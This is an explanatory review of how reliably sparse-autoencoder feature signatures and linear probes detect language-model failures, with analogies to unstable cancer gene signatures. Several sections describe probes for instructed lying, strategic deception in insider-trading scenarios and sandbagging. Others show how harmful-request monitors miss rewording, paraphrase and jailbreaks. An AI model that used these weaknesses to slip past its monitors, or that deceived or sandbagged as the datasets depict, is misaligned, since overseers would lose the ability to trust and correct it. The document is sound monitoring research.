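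Gene-expression signatures, which are lists of genes whose activity in a tumor predicts how the disease will develop, have the same weakness. A list of 70 genes for breast cancer became a commercial test, with an AUROC of about 0.7. *Prediction of breast cancer prognosis using gene set statistics provides signature stability* summarizes two influential criticisms from 2005. Ein-Dor and colleagues resampled the data behind the 70-gene list and found many other lists that predicted about equally well but shared few genes. Michiels and colleagues found that the lists from seven published cancer studies were highly unstable.

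*Interpretation of microarray data in cancer* shows how much a list of selected genes can depend on which patients are sampled. The study drew 78 of 97 breast cancer patients at random 500 times and each time listed the 50 genes most correlated with prognosis. In total, 564 different genes made at least one list. Only 14 of the 70 genes in the published signature appeared in more than half of the lists, as did 10 genes outside the signature.

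Predictions can be much more stable than the feature lists used to make them. *Effects of sample size on robustness and prediction accuracy* used 1,418 breast cancer samples pooled from eight datasets. Getting two lists to share half their genes might take thousands of samples, but 200 to 300 were enough for the two lists' predictions to match in 90–95% of cases. Different genes can reflect the same underlying process, so an unstable list can still give a reliable score. The list is a poor basis for explaining the outcome, though, because a different sample would have produced a different list. This matters more for an SAE signature than for a plain probe, since readable features are the signature's main advantage.

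Classifiers with similar average accuracy can also disagree about individual cases. *A comprehensive analysis of prognostic signatures* (Reyal, van Vliet et al., 2008) compared nine breast cancer signatures built by different methods from different patients. The nine performed about equally well overall, but for half of the samples at least one signature disagreed with the others. Two failure detectors with the same AUROC could likewise flag different inputs, so it is worth checking their agreement case by case.

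### Shuffled labels

A direct way to measure what luck can achieve is to shuffle the labels "failure" and "success" among the prompts and run the whole procedure again, including the selection of features. After B shuffles, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of shuffles that score at least as high as the real labels) / (B + 1)

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends this formula for a wider family of controls that includes shuffling. Adding 1 to the numerator and denominator prevents a p-value of zero. With 100 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.0099.

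The result of the control depends on which prompts can exchange labels. If the researcher shuffles the labels among all 300 prompts of the audit, the AUROC of feature 17,491 falls to about 0.5. The feature easily passes this control, which tests whether its real score could be luck. If the researcher shuffles labels only among prompts with the same object, the keys prompts still contain 42 failures after every shuffle. The feature then scores about 0.84 each time, so its real score is not unusual. This second control tests whether the feature adds any information beyond the object.

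### Random genes

Another control is to choose the genes at random. Venet, Dumont and Detours (2011), in *Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome*, first tested three signatures that should have nothing to do with breast cancer, including one for the effect of laughter after a meal and one for social defeat in mice. All three were significantly associated with the survival of 295 patients. The study then compared each of 47 published breast cancer signatures with 1,000 random gene sets of the same size. Twenty-eight were not significantly better than the random sets, and 11 did worse than the median random set. More than 90% of random sets with over 100 genes were significant predictors at the 5% level.

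The rate of cell division confounds these associations. Patients whose tumor cells divide quickly tend to do worse, and 58% of the measured genes were correlated with an index of cell division. Adjusting for this index removed almost all of the association with survival for both published and random signatures. Correcting for multiple tests would not have solved the problem, because 17% of all genes remained significant after a correction, and 91% of those were correlated with the index. When Venet and colleagues deleted the known cell-division genes from one signature, the remaining genes were still much more correlated with the index than genes in general. Similarly, deleting every feature labelled "keys" from a signature might leave others that respond to the same word.

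The equivalent control for an SAE signature is to train the same classifier on random sets of k features, preferably ones that fire about as often as the chosen features. A signature that does no better than these random sets may still detect failures, but its particular features and their labels explain little.

*A Tumor initiating cell-enriched prognostic signature for HER2+:ERα− breast cancer* objects that Venet and colleagues tested the three unrelated signatures on only one group of patients, and argues that a random signature would fail on others. The paper describes using an algorithm to optimize signatures on one group until high-risk patients had more than 20 times the hazard (the rate of bad outcomes) of low-risk ones. These signatures were useless on other groups. Independent data therefore expose overfitting, but not necessarily a confound. When Venet and colleagues repeated their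 comparison on a second group of patients, only about 30% of the published signatures beat the best 5% of random sets. Fast cell division is dangerous for new patients too, so random genes still predict their outcomes. "The keys" has no such general connection with failure, and a detector that relies on it would stop working once the prompts changed.

Several independent tests are better than one, provided researchers don't try too many candidates on them. *A multi-gene signature predicts outcome in patients with pancreatic ductal adenocarcinoma* reports a search through more than five million random signatures. Of these, 1,138 were significant in each of three groups of patients, but none was significant in a fourth group after correction for multiple tests.

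### Randomized models and randomized SAEs

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans made a dead salmon appear to respond to photographs of people. Neural networks allow a control that biology doesn't, because researchers can replace a model's trained weights with random numbers and repeat the analysis. The paper's experiments use plain probes, not SAE features. Probes on BERT, an older language model, predicted whether film reviews were positive much better than guessing at every layer, but they were not statistically distinguishable at any layer from probes on 100 randomly reinitialized copies of BERT. A random network still transforms each word in a consistent way, so its activations contain information about which words are present.

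SAE features can also look meaningful even when the underlying model is untrained. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on normal and randomized versions of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In many settings, automatically written labels scored about as well for the randomized models as for the trained ones. However, features from the randomized models fired mostly on one or a few distinct tokens, while features from the trained models became less tied to single tokens in later layers.

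Training the language model makes a clearer difference when the features have to predict a given label. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) found in *SAEBench* that SAEs trained on Pythia-1B did significantly better in sparse probing than SAEs trained on a randomized version of the model. But plain probes still reached 84% accuracy on the randomized model, compared with 94% on the trained one.

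Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomized parts of the SAE instead. In one version, they fixed the encoder's directions at random values and trained only its activation thresholds and the decoder. On Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 features to choose from, the best single feature for each concept averaged 0.65 accuracy at one setting, compared with 0.70 for a fully trained SAE. When they randomized the decoder's directions and trained the encoder, the score was also 0.70. They conclude that the number of features can inflate such scores. The trained model's activations contain information about the concepts, so some random directions will capture it, and a search through tens of thousands will find them. A good score for the best feature is therefore weak evidence that the SAE has isolated the concept.

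The randomized model is the more informative control for a failure signature because it has none of the learned computation that makes the original model succeed or fail. Its activations carry little information beyond the words in the prompt and their order. If features from a randomized GPT-2 small predicted the audit's failures as well as features from the trained model, the prediction would almost certainly come from the wording. The audit didn't include this control, but features from the randomized model would probably have matched feature 17,491, since the word "keys" alone predicts the failures just as well.

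## Do the features respond to the failure or to the wording around it?

Randomizing a model checks a whole prediction at once. To learn what one feature responds to, researchers can keep the wording and remove the behavior, or keep the behavior and change the wording. The fullest test of this kind on SAE features comes from *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, in which Ma, Liang and colleagues looked for features of reasoning, meaning text that works through a problem step by step. Reasoning isn't a failure, but they chose their features the same way people choose features for a failure signature, by comparing activations on two sets of texts.

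### Choosing the candidates

Ma and colleagues compared 1,000 passages of reasoning with 1,000 passages of general web text, each 64 tokens long. They took each feature's maximum activation in each passage, computed Cohen's d between the two sets, and kept the 100 features with the largest d. In their main experiments, they repeated this in 14 configurations, combining seven choices of model and layer with two sources of reasoning text (solutions to hard mathematics problems and step-by-step answers to general questions). The search succeeded by the usual standards, with the average d of the chosen features ranging from 0.68 to 1.04 across configurations.

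The two sources produced very different lists, though. In the Gemma 3 models, only 11 to 32 of the 100 features chosen with the mathematics solutions were also chosen with the general answers. Features that tracked reasoning in general should have appeared on both lists. With 1,000 passages from each source, sampling luck probably explains only a small part of the difference.

### Adding a few words to unrelated text

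Ma and colleagues next tested whether words alone could activate the features. For each feature, they listed the tokens on which it fired most strongly in the reasoning text, inserted a few of them into web passages, and measured how much the feature's activation rose. They tried eight kinds of insertion, such as putting three tokens at the start, scattering them through the passage, or adding a common three-token sequence, and classified each feature by the kind that affected it most. The table adds up the results from the 14 configurations.

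| Response to inserted tokens | Cohen's d | Share of the 1,400 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.8 or more | 44% |
| Medium | 0.5 to 0.8 | 12% |
| Weak | 0.2 to 0.5 | 18% |
| Little or none | below 0.2, or not significant | 26% |

The paper's headline result is that 45% to 90% of the features responded at least weakly, depending on the configuration. This includes features that barely responded, since a d of 0.2 corresponds to an AUROC of only about 0.56. The share that responded strongly ranged from 23% to 66%. The effect also depends on the model. In two older Gemma 2 models, 43% to 56% of the features responded at least weakly, but no more than 8% responded strongly.

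Sometimes the inserted tokens had a larger effect than real reasoning. For Gemma 3 4B at layer 27, the average d was 1.47 for inserted tokens and 0.89 for the mathematics solutions. The comparison favors the insertions because it uses the most effective of eight insertions for each feature. The experiment also lacks a control with unrelated tokens, so part of the response may come from disrupting the passage. Even so, a feature that responds strongly to three words inserted into a text that contains no reasoning is a poor candidate for the label "reasoning".

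### Writing counterexamples

This left 364 features that responded little to inserted tokens. Ma and colleagues tested whether 248 of them, up to 20 from each configuration, responded to broader patterns of wording. They gave a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, each feature's strongest tokens and some passages that activated the feature, and had the model guess what the feature detects. The model then wrote five passages that contained the suspected pattern but no reasoning, and five paraphrases of reasoning passages that kept the meaning but changed the wording. It could repeat this for up to ten rounds.

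The thresholds for a valid counterexample depended on M, the feature's maximum activation on the original reasoning passages. A passage without reasoning counted as a false positive if it activated the feature above 0.5M. A paraphrase counted as a false negative if the activation stayed below 0.05M. The search ended early once it had found three of each.

Feature 1123 of Gemma 3 4B, a typical example, fired on passages in which the writer plans how to answer a question. Gemini generated the hypothesis that it responds to "I" combined with words like "first", "next", "effectively" and "thoroughly". A passage about filtering a colony's water supply that was full of these words activated the feature strongly. A paraphrase of a subtraction problem about stickers did not, although it kept the arithmetic and removed only the first-person planning.

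None of the 248 features qualified as a genuine reasoning feature, nor did any of the 117 from three other models. In a small supplementary experiment, Ma and colleagues artificially increased three of the top features, one at a time. Accuracy on two hard reasoning benchmarks never improved and sometimes fell sharply, so the features can affect the output, but there is no sign that they improve reasoning.

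None of the 248 features passed, but the test shows that counterexamples exist and doesn't measure how common they are. A feature could fail after three false positives and three false negatives, and ten rounds allowed 50 attempts at each, so even one that stayed active on 90% of paraphrases could fail. Counterexamples were usually easy to find, however. The paper gives the length of the search for 153 features, and 75% of those searches ended within two rounds, when Gemini had written at most ten candidates of each kind.

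Gemini wrote the guess and the counterexamples for each feature, and also gave the final verdict. Some of its paraphrases are debatable. The one about stickers states which operation solves the problem, whereas the original works towards it, so a reader might say that the paraphrase contains less reasoning. The study also did not run the same procedure on a feature known to track its concept, so it is unclear how often a good feature would pass.

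Other evidence suggests that false negatives are common even among interpretable features. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) had language models write new texts similar to those that activate a feature. Many interpretable features failed to fire on the new texts, although human raters confirmed the resemblance. On average, features were less sensitive in larger SAEs. A signature that depends on one such feature would miss failures even if the feature's label were correct.

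### Why a sparsity penalty favors cues

Ma and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why SAE features might respond to cues. They model the activation vector for a piece of reasoning as the sum of two parts:

h = a v₁ + b g

Here v₁ is a single direction that represents a cue, such as the word "wait", which recurs in reasoning text. The vector g represents everything that varies from one piece of reasoning to the next, and it spreads randomly and evenly over k − 1 other directions, v₂ to v_k. The numbers a and b set the strength of each part. An idealized SAE already has all k directions, as the columns of a matrix W, and only has to choose the activations z that minimize

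‖h − Wz‖² + λ Σᵢ |zᵢ|

This is the loss from Templeton and colleagues with every direction given length 1. Because the directions are at right angles, the SAE can choose each activation separately. The best activation for a direction is h's component along it, reduced in size by λ/2, or zero if the component is smaller than λ/2. The cue's activation is therefore a − λ/2. The other components have a typical size of b/√(k − 1), which shrinks as the behavior spreads over more directions, while the penalty stays the same.

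Suppose that both parts have strength 1 and λ is 0.4, so every component loses 0.2. The cue's activation is 0.8. If the behavior spreads over 4 directions, its components have a typical size of 0.5, and about half of its energy (its squared length) survives. If it spreads over 100 directions, the typical size is 0.1, few components exceed 0.2, and only about 1% of the energy survives. The theorem puts an upper bound on the average energy that survives:

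E[z₂² + … + z_k²] ≤ b² √(2/π) · e^(−u²/2) / u, where u = λ√(k − 1) / (2b)

Here, u is the threshold λ/2 divided by the typical size of a component. For the 100 directions in the example, u is 2 and the bound is about 5%. With 400 directions, u is 4 and the bound is below 0.01%. Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for SAEs that keep a fixed number of the largest activations and set the rest to zero.

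The theorem assumes that the cue lies along one direction and that the behavior spreads evenly over many, but this would have to be tested in a real model. It also fixes the SAE's directions in advance, whereas a real SAE learns them and could end up with features for common forms of reasoning. The theorem is best read as motivation for the experiments, which is how Ma and colleagues present it.

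It also doesn't show that a linear probe on the raw activations would do better. The spread-out part averages to zero, so if other text contains neither part, the probe would have little to use except the cue.

### From single features to combinations

These experiments test whether single features represent reasoning. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that information about reasoning could be distributed across many features, and their results don't rule out a useful combination. Feature 1123 fires on the story about the water supply, but a feature for mathematical content presumably would not, so a signature that requires both could exclude the story. The counterexamples are weak evidence against such a signature because Gemini wrote each of them to fool one feature. A fair test would have Gemini write passages that raise the combined score.

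Combining features helps only if they make different mistakes, which the top ten features in the GPT-2 audit mostly did not.

### Detecting an instruction to lie

For deception and harmful requests, the most direct evidence about wording comes from plain probes. A signature might behave differently, but one fitted to the same data could use the same cues.

Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, asked Gemma 3 models of four sizes 1,000 factual questions, with instructions to answer either honestly or falsely. Plain probes on the last token of the answer separated the two conditions with an AUROC of at least 0.998. Kumar then added a style to both instructions, such as that of a pirate or a formal academic, and applied the same probes to the new answers. The mean AUROC over eight styles was highest for the 4-billion-parameter model, at 0.76, and was about chance, at 0.49,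 for the largest model, which has 27 billion parameters.

Much of the collapse in the largest model comes from the choice of layer. The probe that scored 0.49 was at layer 27. In a later experiment, a probe trained on neutral answers at layer 34 averaged about 0.92 over the same eight styles. Neutral answers gave little basis for choosing between these layers, because every probe beyond the first 30% of the network scored above 0.996 on them. The 4-billion-parameter model's average also differs between the two experiments (0.76 and 0.91), and the paper doesn't explain why.

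Kumar made the training data more varied by adding answers in four of the styles, then tested on the other four. The mean AUROC on the unseen styles rose from 0.92 to 0.98 for both the 4-billion-parameter and the 27-billion-parameter model. This gain is useful, but the paper emphasizes a much larger recovery, from 0.49 to 0.98, most of which comes from the change of layer.

Even a probe that works in every style may be detecting something other than lies. Depending on the model, 29% to 41% of the answers given under the instruction to lie contained the correct answer. The probes responded to these failed lies much as they did to successful ones. For the largest model, the AUROC was 1.000 on questions where the lie succeeded and 0.998 where it failed. The probes seem to detect that the model has been told to lie, whether or not its answer is false.

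This makes a large difference if the failure mode is a false answer. For the 4-billion-parameter model, 592 of the 1,000 attempted lies succeeded and 408 failed. Imagine a probe that separates the two instructions perfectly but gives successful and failed lies the same score. Each false answer then outranks the 1,000 honest answers and ties with the 408 failed lies, so as a detector of false answers the probe has an AUROC of

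(1,000 + 408/2) / 1,408 ≈ 0.86

This assumes that all the honest answers were correct and that the count of successful lies is accurate. That count is rough because it relies on string matching. One answer correctly named World War II but was counted as a lie because it didn't contain "WWII".

Testing on unseen styles doesn't resolve the problem, because every style used the same two basic instructions. Kumar thinks the probes more likely improved at recognizing the instruction than at detecting deception itself. They could still help flag a model that has been instructed to deceive, but it is not known whether they would detect a model that lies without such an instruction.

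The probes also transferred badly between kinds of deception. In the largest model, the probe trained on false answers had an AUROC of 0.15 on data in which the model's statements contradict its beliefs, so it tended to score honest statements as more deceptive than dishonest ones. This could happen if some cue appears with deception in one dataset and with honesty in the other. The exact figures are uncertain, because the six transfers between datasets in this model have an average AUROC of 0.42 in the main results but 0.60 in a follow-up that was supposed to reproduce them.

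### Harmful requests and harmless copies

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, found related problems with plain probes for harmful requests. They trained each probe on one collection of harmful requests and one of ordinary requests. Accuracy was at least 98.8% on held-out requests from the same collections, but between 0% and 43% on AdvBench and HarmBench. These two collections contain only harmful requests, so accuracy on them equals recall.

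A badly placed threshold can't explain all of this. One probe on Gemma 3 27B flagged none of the harmful requests in HarmBench but about 10% of the harmless requests in Dolly, an unseen dataset. Lowering the threshold to catch the harmful requests would keep all those false positives and might add more.

Wang and colleagues tested what the probes were responding to by having GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each request while keeping its grammar and length. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged between 63% and 92% of these harmless copies. When GPT-4o also paraphrased the copies from AdvBench and HarmBench, the probes flagged at most 17%. They also flagged 40% to 80% of a set of safe questions with alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process".

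Wording alone was enough to separate the original collections, since a naive Bayes classifier that uses only the frequencies of words and short phrases did so with 84% to 100% accuracy. The experiments with rewritten requests go further by changing the wording and recording how the probes respond, but they have two weaknesses.

Some of the harmless copies may be nonsense. The instructions to GPT-4o suggested turning "launder money" into "lauder clothes", and a probe might react to such odd phrases for reasons unrelated to the structure of the request.

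The probes may have passed the paraphrased copies just because the copies were unfamiliar, since they also classified most unfamiliar harmful requests as harmless. Paraphrasing the original harmful requests in the same way would have helped to test this, because if the probes stopped flagging those too, they would be following the phrasing. Wang and colleagues did not report this comparison.

The failures also don't show that the models lack the relevant information. When asked directly whether requests were harmful, three of the models were right at least 96.5% of the time on each of four collections. More varied training data help a probe use that information. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, trained plain probes on a mixture of datasets and tested them on a dataset left out of the mixture. With Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC on HarmBench was 0.81. It rose to 0.91 when they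 added an instruction to classify the request after the request itself and took the activations from the end of that instruction.

A detector may use features that respond to wording but fail on new data for other reasons. David and Fomin cite earlier work by Fomin in which the AUROC of detectors for malicious prompts was 8 to 16 points lower on held-out datasets. Some SAE features acted as shortcuts for recognizing a dataset, but they did not causally account for the gap.

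### Separating the failure from its cues

Most of the training data described here contain failures with a certain wording and non-failures without it. A detector of the failure and a detector of the wording give the same answers on such data. They differ only on the other two combinations:

| | Usual wording | Different wording |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | Both detectors fire | Only the failure detector fires |
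| No failure | Only the wording detector fires | Neither detector fires |

A signature should therefore be tested on prompts that contain the cues but no failure, to measure its false-positive rate where mistakes are most likely, and on prompts where the failure occurs without the cues, to measure its recall. Both tests must use the same threshold. The GPT-2 audit had 3 prompts of the first kind and 19 of the second, and a detector based on "keys" gets all 22 wrong.

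Candidate cues can come from the tokens that most strongly activate the signature's features, or from the words that a naive Bayes classifier relies on. It is better to put these cues into natural sentences than to insert them at random. It is also better to include a control with unrelated words. Finding cues that raise the signature's combined score matters more than finding cues that activate individual features, because only the combined score triggers an alarm.

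Paraphrasing also lets us compare the signature's score on two wordings of the same failure. If the signature tracks the failure, the score should change little. The same person or model should paraphrase both failures and non-failures, because otherwise the paraphraser's style becomes a new cue.

If the failure is in the model's output, editing the prompt can change whether the model fails. For example, GPT-2 small usually gives the right name when another object replaces "the keys", so a low score on the edited prompt would be correct. Researchers therefore have to rerun the model on every edited prompt and label the new output before judging the signature. Harmful requests don't have this complication because their label depends only on their meaning.

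The results should also be reported as error rates over all the edited cases, including those where the signature worked. Three counterexamples are enough to disprove the claim that a feature fires only on reasoning, but a monitor can still be useful if it makes some errors, and its users need to know how many to expect.

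## Do combinations of features detect better than a plain probe?

Several research groups have tested whether sparse probes, which use only a few features, transfer better to new kinds of input than plain probes do. In most of the comparisons, the plain probe did at least as well. The hypothesis was that a plain probe can add up faint cues from every number in the activation vector, so it has many ways to learn the wording of its training data instead of the failure. A sparse probe should have less opportunity to use accidental cues if its features represent meaningful concepts such as violence or deceit.

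Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind point out that a probe trained on enough data doesn't fit noise, meaning patterns that hold only in its training examples. How well it transfers to data from other sources then depends on how much it relies on the true signal rather than on spurious correlations, which hold only in data from the same source as its training examples.

### A test on harmful requests

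In 2025 the DeepMind team tested the hypothesis on requests with harmful intent, using the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B. A request counted as harmful whether or not the model complied.

The team altered many of the requests so that their wording would be a poor guide to whether they were harmful. They added jailbreaks, texts meant to trick a model into complying, to some of the harmful requests. In others, they kept the harmful text but changed the task to something harmless, such as counting the words in it. The sources, jailbreaks and harmless rewrites in the out-of-distribution test were all different.

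| | Training | Out-of-distribution test |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | HarmBench (harmful) and Alpaca (harmless) | AdvBench (harmful), alarming-looking requests that models often refuse by mistake, and an internal set of chats |
| Jailbreaks | Three role-play prompts and an adversarial suffix | "Evil confidant" and a prompt by the jailbreaker Pliny |
| Harmless rewrites | Count the words; ignore this item in a list | Repeat in capitals; list synonyms |
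| Examples | 4,046, plus 1,014 for validation | 3,850 |

A plain probe at layer 20 had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and about 0.999 out of distribution. No single SAE feature could fit even the training data. Sparse probes with more features fit it and scored almost perfectly on new examples from the same sources. But they did worse than the plain probe out of distribution, where Smith and colleagues had predicted they would do better.

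The post is inconsistent about how many features this took. According to its summary, sparse probes fit the training data at about k = 20. According to its results section, k of 5 or more largely closes the gap to the plain probe, though a small gap usually remains. In both passages, the sparse probes transferred less well.

The team suspected that the SAEs did worse because they had not been trained on the model's own conversations. Further training on chat data closed only about half the gap. The plain probe also benefited from the SAEs, because the team had used SAE features to find and remove formatting differences between HarmBench and Alpaca before training the probe.

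The score of 0.999 is surprising because Wang and colleagues' plain probes caught at most 43% of the requests in HarmBench and AdvBench after training on other datasets. One likely reason for the gap is that the DeepMind training data contained harmful text in harmless requests, so a probe could not succeed by recognizing alarming words. The 0.999 is also an AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, whereas the 43% is recall, which does. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that a threshold set on one dataset did not transfer to another, and that plain probes flagged 29% to 42% of the benign but harmful-sounding prompts in an independent set. The DeepMind score is evidence about one well-designed training set, so it doesn't show that plain probes for harmful requests are generally reliable.

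### A hundred other tasks

A single task might happen to suit plain probes. Kantamneni and colleagues compared the two approaches on 113 tasks, from recognizing front-page headlines to deciding whether one sentence logically follows from another. They used Gemma 2 9B and repeated the core experiments on Llama 3.1 8B.

Their main comparison measures what SAE probes would add to a practitioner's toolkit. The toolkit starts with five methods that use raw activations, including logistic regression and small neural networks. For each task, the practitioner picks the method with the best AUROC on validation data and records its AUROC on test data. The practitioner then repeats the procedure with SAE probes among the candidates, and any increase in test AUROC is the benefit of adding them.

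When training data was plentiful and balanced, the practitioner picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. This was unsurprising, because a plain probe has little trouble finding a good direction under those conditions. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore made the conditions harder:

| Difficulty | Range tested | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| Little training data | 2 to 1,024 examples | No meaningful gain from SAE probes |
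| Unequal classes | 5% to 95% positive examples | No meaningful gain |
| Wrong labels | Up to 50% of labels flipped | No advantage over logistic regression |
| Shifted test data | Eight out-of-distribution tests | Logistic regression did better |

For wrong labels and shifted data, they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression. The validation data no longer resembled the test data, so they could not use it to choose a method fairly.

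Small and unequal samples are the most important case for a failure signature, because researchers often have few examples of a failure. If restricting a probe to meaningful features helps anywhere, it should help there. Under ordinary conditions, though, probes with more features did better than probes with fewer, and SAEs that kept more features active on each token gave better probes.

An early version of the study looked more favorable to SAE probes. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post by the study's two lead authors, Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels, describes how SAE probes had seemed to win on some datasets with very noisy labels. Those wins came from picking the best method by test score. When Kantamneni and Engels used validation score instead, they could no longer tell in advance when the SAE probe would be better.

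A feature with a correct label can still fail on shifted data. In one test, the task was to detect the phrase "living room" in a sentence, and the SAE had a feature that responds to living rooms. That feature alone had an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences and 0.64 on French translations. It did not fire on the French phrase, and it fired more strongly on English than on any of the other 15 languages tested. Dropping features with irrelevant labels recovered only a small part of the loss on shifted data, so spurious features were probably not the main problem.

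### What happens when probes can use every token

The best-known result in favor of features comes from Bricken and colleagues' work on bioweapon prompts. They tested their classifiers on prompts translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or converted into base64, which encodes text as letters, digits and symbols. They report an AUROC of 0.96 for the classifier that used features and 0.90 for the one that used raw activations. On the "human" set, raw activations did slightly better in the experiment with Claude 3 Sonnet. The comparison covers one subject, and the SAE behind the 0.96 was trained mostly on biology text.

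The features did best when the classifier took each one's maximum over the whole prompt. Kantamneni and colleagues point out that doing the same with raw activations makes a poor baseline. Suppose an activation vector has only two numbers, and the model represents harm as the first minus the second. One token has the vector (3, −2), which gives a harm score of 5, and another has (−1, 4), which gives −5. Taking the maximum of each number separately produces (3, 4), which gives −1, so the first token's strong sign of harm is lost. Pooling works better on SAE features because each feature already corresponds to its own direction.

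A better baseline lets a plain probe learn which tokens to use. Kantamneni and colleagues built one that learns two directions, q and v, and calculates

score = Σₜ aₜ (xₜ · v), where aₜ = exp(xₜ · q) / Σₛ exp(xₛ · q)

Here xₜ is the activation vector at token t. Its product with v measures how much the token looks like the target, and its product with q determines the token's weight aₜ. The weights add up to 1, so the score is a weighted average over the tokens.

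This baseline removed much of the SAE probes' apparent advantage. When both methods used only the last token, SAE probes won on 2.2% of datasets. When only the SAE probes could use the maximum over all tokens, they won on 19.6% of a random sample of 60 datasets, but this fell to 8.7% once the plain probes could use all tokens too. Smith and colleagues saw little benefit from pooling across tokens in their task, perhaps because Gemma gathers the relevant information at the end of the user's message.

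The same issue affects *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025), which found that SAE classifiers using many tokens beat raw-activation baselines using one token on safety-related datasets. But pooling may not explain the whole disagreement. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) note that the positive and negative studies also differ in their models, data, feature selection and classifiers.

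Features may have a clearer advantage when there are no labelled failures, because a plain probe can't be trained without them. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) gives only safe examples to its detectors, which flag unusual inputs. On models with at least 8 billion parameters, one such method had a mean AUROC of 0.692 on raw activations and 0.806 on SAE features. This doesn't contradict Kantamneni and colleagues, who always had labels. The paper cites them as finding advantages for SAE probes when data are scarce, unbalanced, mislabelled or shifted, but their published results show no consistent advantage in any of these conditions. A detector of unusual inputs is less specific than a signature, because an input can be unusual without involving the named failure.

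### The comparison on strategic deception

Detecting deception is closer to the purpose of a failure signature. In 2025 Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior, trained plain probes to detect strategic deception, in which a model misleads someone to achieve a goal. They also tried SAE probes, and Smith and colleagues report that the plain probes did better, but give no figures.

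Later studies have reused four of the datasets. In Roleplaying, the model answers as a character who has a reason to lie. In the two Insider Trading datasets, the model acts as a trader that has used inside information. Insider Trading Report contains its reports to a manager, and Insider Trading Confirm contains its answers when the manager asks about the trade directly. Sandbagging contains cases where a model deliberately does badly on a test of its abilities. GPT-4o labelled each response as honest, deceptive or ambiguous, so the labels depend on what the model wrote and not only on what it was told to do. This avoids one weakness of Kumar's experiment.

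Plain probes vary widely in how well they do on these datasets. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) trained probes on pairs with different instructions but identical answers. On a test set built the same way, four of its five probes scored above 0.95. On Roleplaying, where the deception is in the answer itself, the best scored 0.706. Apollo Research's probe scored 0.964 on Roleplaying with the much larger Llama 3.3 70B. The paper gives the difference in model size as a plausible explanation.

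Transfer between the four datasets is uneven too. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a plain probe for Llama 3.1 8B on the Roleplaying dataset. Its AUROC was 0.874 on Insider Trading Confirm, 0.706 on Insider Trading Report and 0.606 on Sandbagging. Probes trained on the target datasets scored between 0.869 and 0.950, so the activations contained the information needed to detect deception, but the Roleplaying probe relied on the wrong directions.

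Yoo and Skapars then limited the probe to a few principal components, the directions along which the training activations vary most. With an average of 14 or 15 components, the probe reached 0.929 on Insider Trading Report and 0.832 on Sandbagging. Its weights still came only from Roleplaying, but they chose the components using labels from the target datasets, so these scores are an upper bound and not the result of a practical method. When they instead chose the components with the most weight in the Roleplaying probe, transfer was no better than before.

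*Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) supports the idea with another set of directions, found by contrasting harmful and harmless personas. Across ten evaluation datasets, probes limited to these directions generalized better than probes on raw activations. Neither study used SAE features, but together they suggest that limiting a probe to a few directions can improve transfer if they are the right ones. Ranking SAE features by how well they separate the training examples does not guarantee finding the right directions.

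### Newer SAEs

The SAEs in the 2024 and 2025 comparisons may have been poor. Kantamneni and colleagues tested eight designs released over about fourteen months and found that newer designs did slightly better at probing, but the trend was not statistically significant. The newest was the Matryoshka SAE, which learns to reconstruct activations with nested sets of features. The smallest set has to give a usable reconstruction on its own, which encourages it to contain general features. According to *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), Gemma Scope 2, the collection of SAEs for Gemma 3, uses this kind of training.

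Plain probes also did better in a more recent comparison, *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which uses artificial activations so that the features in each vector are known exactly. The best SAE design, a Matryoshka SAE, reached an F1 of about 0.88, where F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. Plain probes averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. Missing concepts can't explain the SAE's lower score, because the experimenters put every concept into the data.

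Single features can still detect simple topics well. In *The Signs Were Always There* (2026), the best SAE feature of Gemma 3 4B had a mean accuracy of 0.891 on four text-classification datasets, compared with 0.837 for the best single unit built from the model's raw dimensions. This shows that a learned feature is more useful than an arbitrary coordinate, but not that it is better than a plain probe, which combines all the coordinates.

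*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) tested linear probes and SAEs on artificial data in which the test examples combined familiar features in ways absent from training, and both methods failed. A real failure in an unfamiliar setting may well be such a combination, so a plain probe isn't trustworthy just because it outperforms a detector built from interpretable features.

### Features that miss cases

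Tian and colleagues found that interpretable features can fail to activate on new texts resembling their usual examples. They tested each feature on ten such texts and measured its sensitivity as the share that activated it. Most features did well. In an SAE with a million features for Gemma 2 2B, 1,347 features in the sample scored at least 0.9 for interpretability. Of these, 82 activated on no more than half of the new texts, and 23 on no more than a fifth. Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 in SAEs with a million. It also fell as Matryoshka SAEs grew. These averages may be too high, because the study excluded rare features and those that stopped activating when their examples were shortened. These exclusions removed 79% of the features in the largest SAEs.

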